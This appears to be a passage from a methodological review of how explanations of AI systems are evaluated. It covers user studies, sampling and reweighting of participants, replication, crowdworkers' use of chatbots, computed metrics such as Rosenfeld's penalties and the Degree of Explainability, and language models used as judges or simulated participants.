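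In the first experiment, 45 people practised on 18 situations. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations, without explanations, and named the factor that decided it. Rule-based explanations helped people name the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly helped them predict the advice. People who had seen the rules rated their understanding higher than people who had seen no explanations, but across all participants these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.01).

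The group without explanations also named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three. Van der Waa and colleagues think the situations may have been too intuitive.

In the second experiment, another 45 people chose the dose themselves, with advice that was wrong a third of the time. People given either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none, but did not make significantly better decisions. Their accuracy would have risen as much as their agreement if all the additional advice they followed had been correct. But with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

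Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's "actionability", which they define as its ability to affect or change human behaviour. The insulin explanations succeeded by that definition, but a patient who more readily accepts wrong advice is worse off. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the new behaviour is better. Most of the tasks that Gyevnar and Towers propose would do this.

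### A test with sleep specialists

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals doing a slightly simplified version of their usual work. They marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of real patients. They marked two recordings by hand and then revised their work using an AI's suggestions, and they marked two others with the suggestions from the start. In each pair, one recording came with explanations, such as the AI's confidence and the signals that had influenced its suggestions.

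Experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal, so the researchers used two answer keys. The first was the hospital's routine annotations, made by a single expert for each patient, which were the kind the AI had learned from. The second was a consensus that combined those annotations with the marks the eight specialists had made without help. The F1 scores below combine the share of arousals that someone found with the share of their marks that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

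| | Hospital's annotations | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Specialists revising with the AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The AI made the specialists' marks more like the hospital's, but no closer to the consensus. Whether it improved their work depends on whether the hospital's marks or the consensus is correct, and the experts agreed only slightly more than chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The correct answers for a realistic task can therefore be less certain than those for a simple quiz.

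Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when specialists used the AI to revise their work. That figure is based on each score relative to what the AI achieved alone on the same recording. The specialists' own scores after revising were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. When they had the AI's help from the start, they scored 0.54 with explanations and 0.58 without. Within each condition, every specialist had the same patient's recording, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from differences between the patients.

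The specialists rated the AI's help more useful with explanations (9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 without), but the sessions with explanations took about twice as long. A clinic would need better evidence that explanations improve accuracy before accepting the extra time.

### Skill, reliance and luck

Tasks test whether people can apply what they have learned, as a loan applicant or a doctor needs to. Factual questions test this only indirectly. But people can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to understanding the explanation.

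Participants' prior skill can affect the results. A dietitian could judge the fat on a plate without AI, and most people can guess that alcohol affects an insulin dose. A comparison group or an initial test can account for this on average, but an explanation can do little to improve the performance of participants who are already highly skilled.

People can also score well by relying on the system. Suppose a loan officer has to approve or refuse each applicant and the model is right in a share *a* of cases. If the officer follows correct advice with probability *f* and rejects wrong advice with probability *r*, their expected accuracy is

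*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

An officer who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. An officer who follows 90% of the correct advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice also scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. Only the second officer can tell good advice from bad to any degree. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. In the food study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and the 15-point gap appeared only in the separate figures.

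Blind reliance on the AI can work well, as one of the sleep specialists showed. This person had unexplained suggestions from the start, looked only at what the AI had flagged, accepted nearly all of it and finished in five minutes. The result was the most accurate of the eight in that condition, judged by the total number of arousals.

Luck affects both kinds of task. The correction for guessing assumes that people guess evenly, but participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study favoured some answers. When they saw only the agent's next action, they chose "survive" for 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct for 100. This inflated their score for the agent trained to survive and lowered their scores for others. In decision tasks, luck can affect the outcome, as when a loan officer sensibly approves an applicant who then loses their job and can't repay. Such bad luck matters less over many decisions,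 but a study with twenty loans could easily rank a careless officer above a careful one.

Adding a comprehension test makes it easier to find out why people do badly on a task. If they can't name the main reason for a refusal, the explanation may be unclear. If they can name it but can't predict the next refusal, they may need to know more about how the model weighs its inputs. If they predict well but still accept the model's mistakes, they may not be using the explanation, so a clearer one may not help.

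## Whether the choice of participants makes the result subjective

A test score depends on who takes the test, so even a test with good questions and a correct answer key can mislead. Suppose the bank in the loan example wants to advertise its explanations, so it tests them on its own data analysts, and nearly all the analysts pass. The analysts gave no opinions, and testing similar analysts again would produce about the same score. But the bank's customers would have scored much lower. Critics can fairly say that whoever runs a study can get the result they want by choosing who takes part.

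Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. They call the scores participants give subjective, and think such evaluations are hard to reproduce because each experiment has different participants. In their example, an AI system recognises a bullmastiff, and the explanation highlights only features that dogs in general have. People who know little about dogs may rate this explanation highly, although it leaves out what distinguishes the breed. Prior knowledge affects participants' test scores as well as their ratings.

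The analysts' score is still a fact about the analysts, and the bank's only mistake is presenting it as a fact about loan applicants. The choice of participants therefore affects which people a result describes, not whether it is true of them. But a result about analysts is of little use to a researcher who wants to know about applicants unless there is a sound way to generalize from the people tested to the target population.

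### Correcting for the mix of participants

Suppose 90% of experts in statistics answer a question about the explanation correctly, compared with 40% of lay people. A sample that is half experts will average 65%, and a sample with 80% experts will average 80%. If only 10% of the bank's applicants are experts, applicants will average 45%.

Both samples can still give the right answer. The researcher multiplies each group's score by that group's share of the target population and adds the results:

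0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

This is called reweighting. It removes the effect of having too many experts, but at a cost in precision, because the estimate now depends mostly on a small number of lay people. If *w* is a group's share of the target population, *p* its score and *n* the number of its members in the sample, the standard error is the square root of the sum of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the groups. With 100 participants, this gives:

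| Sample | Average score | Estimate for applicants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts, 50 lay people | 65% | 45% after reweighting | 33% to 57% |
| 80 experts, 20 lay people | 80% | 45% after reweighting | 26% to 64% |
| 100 applicants picked at random | 45% | 45% | 35% to 55% |

The researcher with 80% experts would need nearly 400 participants to match the precision of 100 randomly picked applicants.

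To reweight the results, the researcher has to know which participants are experts and what share of applicants are experts. The sample has to include both groups, since weighting can't supply results for a group that nobody tested. The lay people in the sample also have to resemble the lay people who apply to the bank, which is the hardest condition to check. Suppose the researcher recruited them online, and they are more used to reading charts than the lay applicants, only 30% of whom would answer correctly. The true figure for all applicants is then 36%, but reweighting still gives 45%.

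Testing more people of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 participants, 80% of them experts, the unweighted score would be 80%, give or take one point, but this would be a precise estimate for the wrong population. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, also warn that a large sample can be unrepresentative if its members are too alike in relevant ways.

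### Random sampling and random assignment

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) distinguish the target population from the study population (the people available and eligible to take part) and the sample (those who do take part). In the loan example, the target population might be everyone who applies to the bank, the study population might be the adults registered on a recruitment website, and the sample might be the hundred who completed the test.

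Random sampling means picking participants by chance. If the researcher picks them at random from the bank's list of applicants, the sample will roughly match the target population even in characteristics nobody thought to measure, such as eyesight or patience. Picking at random from the recruitment website supports conclusions only about the website's members. In either case some people will decline, and if those who find financial letters confusing are more likely to do so, the score will be too high.

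Random assignment means deciding by chance which participants see which explanation. It makes the groups similar on average, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their scores to the explanations, apart from a margin for luck. This works even with hand-picked participants, but the conclusion then holds only for people like them. Another population might get a smaller benefit or even do better with the other explanation. Suppose experts understand a chart better, while lay people understand a sentence better:

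| | Chart | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% |
| Lay people | 40% | 50% |
| Sample with 80% experts | 80% | 74% |
| Applicants, 10% of them experts | 45% | 53% |

If 500 people with this mix saw each version, the 95% confidence interval for the chart's lead would run from about 1 to 11 percentage points. The result would be statistically significant and true of the people tested, but if the bank acted on it, fewer applicants would understand their letters.

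Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers with user studies, cite an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance but made experts perform worse. They recommend recruiting people with the same background as the intended users. For example, researchers shouldn't test an explanation of loan decisions meant for bank customers only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.

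### Specific objectivity

Average scores depend on who takes the test, but under certain conditions the relative difficulty of the questions does not. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch worked out these conditions in a model of how people answer test questions. In its simplest form, the model says:

odds of a correct answer = person's ability ÷ question's difficulty

Suppose question A has a difficulty of 1. An expert with an ability of 9 has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of answering correctly. A layperson with an ability of 2/3 has odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. Question B is three times as difficult, so the expert's chance falls to 75% and the layperson's to about 18%.

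Now consider only the people who answer exactly one of the two questions correctly:

| | Only A correct | Only B correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% | 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% | 3 |
| Lay people | 0.40 × 0.82 = 32.7% | 0.60 × 0.18 = 10.9% | 3 |

Both groups show that B is three times as difficult as A, although their scores are very different. The ratio equals the odds for A divided by the odds for B, and the person's ability cancels out because it is a factor in both. A sample with any mix of experts and lay people would give the same ratio, apart from luck.

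Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It also means that a comparison between two people does not depend on which questions from the set they answered. The property is "specific" because it holds only for a specified set of people and questions that fit the model.

Real tests may not fit the model. If the questions have three options and people who don't know an answer pick one at random, B will seem 2.8 times as difficult as A among the experts but only 1.8 times as difficult among the lay people. A question can also be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the explanation, for example because it contains a technical term. Researchers can look for such problems by estimating the questions' difficulty separately for each group and comparing the results.

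When the model does fit, researchers can compare people who answered different questions, as long as the tests share enough questions. But to find out how many of the bank's applicants understand their letters, researchers still need to know how ability varies among applicants, so the problem of sampling remains.

### Who takes part in practice

Most papers on AI explanations involve no participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. Of these, 16 were off topic and 109 did not test with people. The remaining 128 did, and they make up 0.7% of all the papers.

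The paper has two small inconsistencies in its counts, neither of which affects the 0.7% figure. It gives the share of the 237 relevant papers that tested with people as 54% in one place and 56% in another, and 54% is correct. Its figures for published papers and preprints add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of the total.

The search terms are a bigger problem, because they included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so the search could easily have missed relevant papers. The figure of 128 must be too low, since Peters and Carman found 220 papers with user studies for their 2023 review, which covered only the period up to July 2022. Suh and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five tested with users. They also point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten relevant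 papers, the share would still be only 7%.

Researchers who do recruit people often recruit the wrong ones. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviews 73 papers that describe 77 user studies:

| Participants | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who are the intended users, such as doctors | 26 | 24 |
| Lay people who are the intended users, such as patients | 18 | 141 |
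| Lay people who are not the intended users | 33 | 165 |

The largest samples are therefore of the least relevant people. If half the participants answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 165 people but about 20 with 24. Researchers often have to choose between getting a fairly precise result and studying the most relevant people.

The reviews disagree about how often researchers test AI specialists. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) found no AI specialists among the target users in 65 studies. Peters and Carman's 2023 review found 23 of 220 papers whose only intended users were technical experts, but it counted anyone with a background in programming or IT as a technical expert.

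Researchers also often don't collect the information they need to correct an unbalanced sample. Of the 152 papers in that review that were only about lay users, 107 gave no indication that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background. Without that information, nobody can reweight the results as in the loan example. Suh and colleagues report that 13 of their 128 papers don't say how many people took part. Many also leave out the participants' education or their relationship to the researchers, which matters because colleagues may have reasons to give favorable responses.

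Medical studies also report little about their participants. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova et al., 2025) reviewed 42 papers in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Most had ten participants or fewer. In 29 papers it was unclear where the study took place, and 38 didn't discuss whether participants were paid. One of the few that did had rewarded them with co-authorship, which gives participants an interest in a good result. None of the 42 studies was preregistered, so readers can't rule out that the researchers dropped some participants after seeing the scores, which can change the result as much as choosing them beforehand.

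Babakov and colleagues also found that 29 of the papers reported no statistical test. Their suspicion that poor methods lead to overly optimistic conclusions is plausible, but their data provide little evidence for it. Papers without a test reported a positive effect in 54% of cases, compared with 46% for papers with one, and with so few papers that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Conclusions about "people" from a few countries

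Peters and Carman's second review examined the nationality of participants in 206 papers. It used the same literature search as their first, so the two reviews probably cover mostly the same papers. Almost half (99) gave no country or region. Of the other 107, 87 included only participants from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), 9 included only participants from other countries, and 11 included both. About 12% of the world's population lives in WEIRD countries.

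A narrow sample isn't a fault in itself. A German bank that wants to know whether its German customers understand its letters has no reason to test people in India. Peters and Carman object to papers that make claims about people in general, and they found such claims in 75 of the 107. The review found no significant difference in the number of countries covered between papers that made broad claims and the rest, so the broad claims don't appear to rest on more varied samples.

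However, Peters and Carman used a strict standard, classifying a paper as making a broad claim if it contained a single unqualified statement about users or people, even if other passages were more careful. One of their examples is from Cheng and colleagues' study of the university admissions algorithm, which concluded that "people do not fully trust algorithms for various reasons". In their earlier review, Peters and Carman suggest replacing this with a past-tense statement about what participants did. Similar edits could probably fix the problem in many of the 75 papers. The papers would be more accurate, but we still wouldn't know whether their results hold elsewhere.

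Participants' culture may matter. Peters and Carman cite psychological studies in which people in the United States tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to circumstances and social norms. Most explanations of AI resemble the first kind, because they describe what happened inside the model. One learning app, for example, tells a student that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". For people who prefer explanations based on outside factors, Peters and Carman suggest saying instead that the exercise suited most other users at the same level.

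They acknowledge that nobody seems to have tested whether people in different countries respond differently to such explanations. The evidence is also mostly about which explanations people give and prefer. Preferences may vary more between cultures than the ability to find the largest number in a list, but people's experience with charts, banks and formal letters also varies. A good way to find out would be to give the same comprehension test to people in several countries and check, as Rasch's model allows, whether any question is unusually hard in one of them. The questions would need to be translated with particular care, since a translation error could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

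### What happens when researchers repeat a study

If the choice of participants made user studies subjective, repeated studies would give conflicting results for no discoverable reason. Researchers have rarely checked this, as Nava Tintarev says in a talk summarised in the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues that explainable AI has few replication studies. She discusses a series on group recommendations, in which the researchers had to consider what to compare the explanations with, whether each participant should see one version or several, whether evaluators should belong to the group or judge it from outside, and how complex the task should be. Changing any of these could alter the result even if the participants stayed the same.

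The main paper behind the talk, by Barile and colleagues (2024), reports two user studies. Neither found that explaining how the system combined the group's preferences improved people's ratings of fairness, consensus or satisfaction. Waterschoot and colleagues' later study of understanding also found no benefit from explanations. The three results are consistent, although two of the studies measured only opinions. Buçinca and colleagues also got the same main results when they repeated their experiments with plates of food.

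The ReproHum project has examined repetition more systematically in natural language processing. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that only about 5% of the field's evaluations with people could be repeated from the published information, and about 20% with the original authors' help. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz and colleagues, 2023) reports that all but one of the experiments the project chose to repeat had flaws that made a straightforward repetition of doubtful value. These findings concern poor records and badly run experiments, so they don't show that well-documented tests give different answers when different people take them.

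A lack of shared methods causes similar problems in research on AI explanations. Only 19 of the 73 papers reviewed in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* used an evaluation framework that also appeared in another of those papers. In the rest, researchers made their own questionnaires and measures or adapted one from a study that appeared only once in the review. If two studies with different questions and participants get different results, nobody can tell whether the questions or the participants are responsible.

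The review adds that even the four studies that used Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale changed it. This criticism seems too harsh. The review describes the scale as nine statements with three possible answers, which matches the form that Hoffman and colleagues gave to experts while developing it. Two of the four studies used eight statements with five possible answers, as in the finished scale. Of the other two, one used five statements with seven possible answers, and one didn't give details.

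Some disagreement between studies is also due to chance. In the earlier example, where 80% of applicants would name the right feature, the results of two studies with a hundred people each will usually be within 11 percentage points of each other. A first result of 80% and a second of 71% are therefore no evidence against the test. With ten people in each study, as in much of the medical research, the results could differ by about 35 points by chance, so a replication that small provides little evidence for or against the original result.

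### Participants who get their answers from AI

A newer problem with online tests is that a participant can give the explanation and the questions to a chatbot and copy its answers. Even if the answers are all correct, they don't measure what the participant understood.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on the website Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reported a later experiment in which the estimate was about 30%, and asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. Fewer people may cheat on multiple-choice questions, which take less effort than writing a summary. But AI has improved greatly since then and can now complete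 a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025) built such a system for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

Participants who ask an AI for answers could greatly change the result of a comprehension test. Suppose 45% of participants would answer a question correctly by themselves, but 30% of all participants ask an AI that is right 95% of the time. The measured score will be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%. Repeating the study on the same website would probably give about 60% again, so the result would be repeatable but about 15 percentage points too high.

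Random assignment doesn't remove the error. If people score 35% without an explanation, and the AI does no better without one, the explanation will seem to add 25 percentage points instead of 10. A comparison between two explanations that the AI reads equally well will instead understate the difference. In the earlier example, the sentence's true 8-point lead over the chart among applicants would appear to be less than 6 points. The reviews by Peters and Carman cover studies published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the participants probably didn't have this kind of help.

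The most reliable remedy is to have people take the test under supervision, for instance at a branch of the bank. That costs more and limits who can take part, but the researcher could assign just a random share of the participants to a supervised session and compare their scores with the rest. If the supervised group gets 45% and the others get 60%, the lower figure is the better estimate of what people understand by themselves, provided that similar people turned up for both. The higher figure may still interest the bank, since some applicants will also ask a chatbot about their letter, but it measures what people can find out with AI rather than what the explanation taught them.

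## Metrics computed without participants

Some researchers prefer to evaluate explanations without participants because it takes a lot of effort to find suitable people and make sure they answer for themselves. Software gives an explanation the same score no matter who runs it, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For this reason, some reviews call only computed metrics objective.

### The risk of confirmation bias

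Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, worries about explanations that a separate algorithm produces after the model has made its decision. Such an explanation may follow quite different logic from the model's. If people still like it or do well with it in a study, the researcher will conclude that it works. Rosenfeld calls this confirmation bias, because the researcher has designed a study that confirms a wrong hypothesis.

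The false explanation in the postcode case could mislead the bank in this way in a survey or comprehension test, but a prediction task could expose it. That is a reason to choose the right study rather than to avoid user studies. Rosenfeld also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform worse. But that experiment was itself a user study, and its result contradicted what researchers expected, which suggests that user studies don't simply confirm researchers' hopes.

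Rosenfeld proposes four metrics, to use alone or alongside user studies:

- *D* is the accuracy a developer would lose by replacing the model with the best one that people can read directly.
- *R* is the number of rules in the explanation.
- *F* is the number of features used to construct it.
- *S* is its stability, meaning how little it changes when the input changes slightly.

Suppose a model that detects cancer is 99.5% accurate and the best readable model is 95.5% accurate. *D* is then 4 percentage points, and the developer has to decide whether that gain justifies using a model nobody can read. For *R*, Rosenfeld subtracts a penalty from the model's accuracy:

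penalty = *λ* × (number of rules − *c*)

Here *c* is the number of rules allowed without penalty, and *λ* is the penalty for each further rule. If *λ* is half a percentage point and *c* is 1, an explanation with five rules loses 2 points. *F* works the same way with features.

Rosenfeld says these metrics "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias" because they don't depend on the task or on the method that produced the explanation. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues reply that choosing a criterion, setting its parameters and weighting it are "still very subjective".

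The choice of *c* in Rosenfeld's formula can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model is 98% accurate with eight rules, and another is 96% accurate with three. With *λ* at half a point and *c* at 1, they score 94.5% and 95%, so the simpler model ranks first. If *c* is 5, which Rosenfeld also suggests as a possible value, they score 96.5% and 96%, so the more accurate model ranks first. A developer can therefore pick the value of *c* that favours the model they prefer.

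Wachowiak and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer complex explanations with several causes. Preferring an explanation isn't the same as understanding it, but the assumption that fewer rules are easier to understand is still a claim about people, so confirming it requires human participants. Rosenfeld partly accepts this and suggests user studies to find suitable values for the penalties.

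Anyone who knows *λ* and *c* can check the scores, so they are still not matters of opinion. But the same is true of scores on a comprehension test with published questions.

### The Degree of Explainability

Sovrano and Vitali propose a more elaborate metric in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*. They adopt the philosopher Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions, so their Degree of Explainability (DoX) estimates how well a text can answer questions about a subject. They define objective evaluation as measurement that "does not rely on subjective opinions", and offer DoX as a cheaper and more objective alternative to "non-deterministic user studies".

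The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the aspects of the subject that the text should explain.
2. Combine each aspect with generic questions. Some are single words, such as "why", "how" and "who", and others are phrases, such as "what if" or "what is the result".
3. Split the text into details, roughly one per clause, and remove near-duplicates.
4. Use a language model to score how pertinently each detail about an aspect answers each question, from 0 to 1. The model turns the question and the detail into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.
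5. For each aspect and question, add up the scores that reach a chosen threshold.
6. Average these sums over all the aspects and all the questions.

In symbols, let *p*(*d*, *q*, *a*) be the pertinence of detail *d* to question *q* about aspect *a*, and let *t* be the threshold. Then

*P*(*q*, *a*) = the sum of *p*(*d*, *q*, *a*) over all details *d* about *a* with *p*(*d*, *q*, *a*) ≥ *t*

average DoX = the sum of *P*(*q*, *a*) over all questions and aspects ÷ (number of questions × number of aspects)

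In one example, the aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom, and the text is "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen". The text scores 0.59 for "what effect", 0.57 for "why" and "how", and zero for "who" and "when". Its average over all the questions is 0.29. A sentence about getting an article into a prestigious journal scores zero because it is about none of these aspects.

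A second example uses invented pertinence scores to show the arithmetic. The text says that aspirin treats pain and reduces inflammation because it inhibits prostaglandin production. The only questions are "why" and "how", and the threshold is 0.5.

| Aspect | Why | How | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pain | 0 (0.4 is below the threshold) | 0 (0.3 is below the threshold) | 0 |
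| Inflammation | 0 (0.4 is below the threshold) | 0 (0.3 is below the threshold) | 0 |
| Prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The average DoX is (1.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.525. Sovrano and Vitali set the threshold at 0.15 instead in their experiments. At that threshold, pain and inflammation would each average 0.35, and the same sentence would score 0.70, a third more. The score also depends on the language model. The explanations of a credit approval system scored 0.83 with one model and 0.63 with another.

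DoX also weights every aspect and every question equally. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that some matter more than others, and that "why" may matter most for AI, but they consider a simple average the most straightforward way to avoid arguing about the weights. Equal weights are still a choice, and a rejected loan applicant probably cares more about why the bank refused the loan than about when.

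Like a comprehension test, DoX does not measure whether an explanation is true, as Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge. They assume that the text is correct and recommend always using DoX with other metrics that check this. A letter that wrongly blames existing debt would probably score about as well as one that correctly blames the applicant's postcode.

### Checking the metric against test scores

Sovrano and Vitali first checked DoX by removing the explanations from two AI systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts heart disease. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.22 for the credit system and from 0.79 to 0.34 for the heart disease system. As they acknowledge, this test only compares explained systems with unexplained ones, so they also used two earlier user studies with 192 participants in total.

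In the first study, 103 people recruited online used the credit system and took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz. About half saw only the basic explanation, and the rest could also open information drawn from 58 web pages. In the second study, 89 university students used the heart disease system and took an 18-question quiz. One group saw the basic explanation, and three others had different ways of exploring the same 103 additional web pages.

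The extra material raised the DoX score from 0.50 to 7.45 for the credit system and from 0.17 to 8.65 for the heart disease system. DoX has no maximum, because every relevant new detail adds to the score. In both studies, people with the extra material did significantly better on the questions that couldn't be answered from the basic explanation.

This is weak evidence for the metric. People who have the answers in front of them should do better than people who don't, and a simple word count would also have given the longer material a higher score. Sovrano and Vitali also took the aspects for DoX from the quizzes, so the metric was based on a list of what the quizzes would cover. A developer predicting how well a new explanation will work has no such list.

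Across the systems, DoX and quiz scores had a correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.38). Those figures imply only four data points, in which case a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The paper's claim that its experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirmed the hypothesis is therefore much too strong.

Sovrano and Vitali also report from the second study that systems with equal DoX scores can differ in how effective they are. One group received the extra material as a document of more than 50 printed pages, while another could ask questions in a search box. Both versions have the same DoX because they contain the same information. Sovrano and Vitali conclude that DoX is not "a complete substitute for user studies" and recommend it for early drafts.

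Sovrano and Vitali tested their metric against quiz scores because these measure what people do, and excluded rating scales because these depend on opinions. So they accept that a study with participants can be objective in their own sense. If quiz scores were just opinions, a metric's agreement with them would be no evidence that the metric is objective.

Critics are right that user studies are expensive and non-deterministic. Researchers can reduce the random error in a study by recruiting more people, but they can't correct a mistake in a metric's formula by running the software again.

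If a metric predicted comprehension well, a developer could use it to score a thousand draft explanations overnight and test only the best few with people. But researchers would first have to show through user studies that the metric predicts comprehension, so it could be no better as evidence of understanding than those studies.

### Metrics and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compared seven common metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations were for predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. The metrics included the number of features changed, the total size of the changes, and how closely the changed case resembled real ones. The 167 participants rated whether each explanation was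 understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate.

Across all 85 explanations, only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined rating, and the correlation was just 0.31. The trust score compares how close the changed case is to real cases with the predicted outcome and to cases with other outcomes. The correlations also varied between datasets. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, had a negative correlation with several ratings for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating.

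Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the metrics. On average, each type of statistical model they used predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time. Adding more metrics often made the predictions worse.

The study had only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 fairly reliably but not one of 0.3. Participants often disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any metric could match their ratings. The results are good evidence against replacing ratings with one of these metrics, but they don't rule out a modest correlation.

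More importantly, these were ratings, not comprehension scores. People have rated empty explanations as highly as useful ones, so a metric that doesn't match their ratings might still predict what they understand. Colin and colleagues' heatmap experiments are a bigger problem for the metrics, because there a faithfulness metric didn't match how well people did on a prediction task.

### Language models as judges

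Developers can also ask a language model to evaluate explanations. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five from industry said that automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text. But interviewees found the scores hard to interpret, and one trusted a score only if it matched their own judgement.

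When a developer asks a language model to judge how satisfying an explanation is, the model is at best predicting people's opinions, so its rating still depends on opinion even though no person gave it. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had 206 people rate 30 explanations and trained a language model to predict whether the average rating would be low, medium or high. The model was right 81% of the time on six explanations it had not seen, compared with 59% before training and 33% for random guessing. The researchers warn that developers might start writing explanations to get high ratings from the model rather than to help people.

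More recent results are mixed. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people and found a rank correlation of 0.69. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.) However, that figure combines ratings of four explanations on eight qualities, such as clarity and transparency. If the model and the people both gave high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, the correlation would be high even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. The correlations for individual qualities ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, though each is based on only four explanations.

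*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to people, but the models' ratings often differed from people's. Neither the models nor the people reliably detected explanations that contained false information.

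Agreement between models and people seems to depend on the question. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), they mostly agreed on whether an explanation of a software failure gave the cause and a useful action, but less on whether it was brief enough. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three judges and a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, but the reported figures imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The judges also disagreed among themselves. Two ranked explanations very similarly for trustworthiness, while the third's ratings had almost no correlation with theirs.

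Judges can do much better when the question has a known answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026) examines explanations of why a system denied a request. Three models were asked whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed, and their replies were compared with the correct answers. GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation whose changes would work above one whose changes wouldn't about 97% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 92% for Gemma-4-31B and only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. A bank could use a good judge to catch bad advice before sending it to applicants, but it still wouldn't know whether the applicants understood the good advice.

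### Language models as participants

A developer can also use a language model in place of a human participant. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five user studies with 14 models as participants. Three measured performance: improving a classifier, learning to make predictions, and making decisions with an AI's advice. In the other two, people said how willing they were to follow advice after a loan refusal or to watch a recommended film.

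The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, and for the learning task it was 0.71. In the original version of that task, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. They got 63.6% right with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in a control group. The three conditions ranked in the same order for eight of the 14 models.

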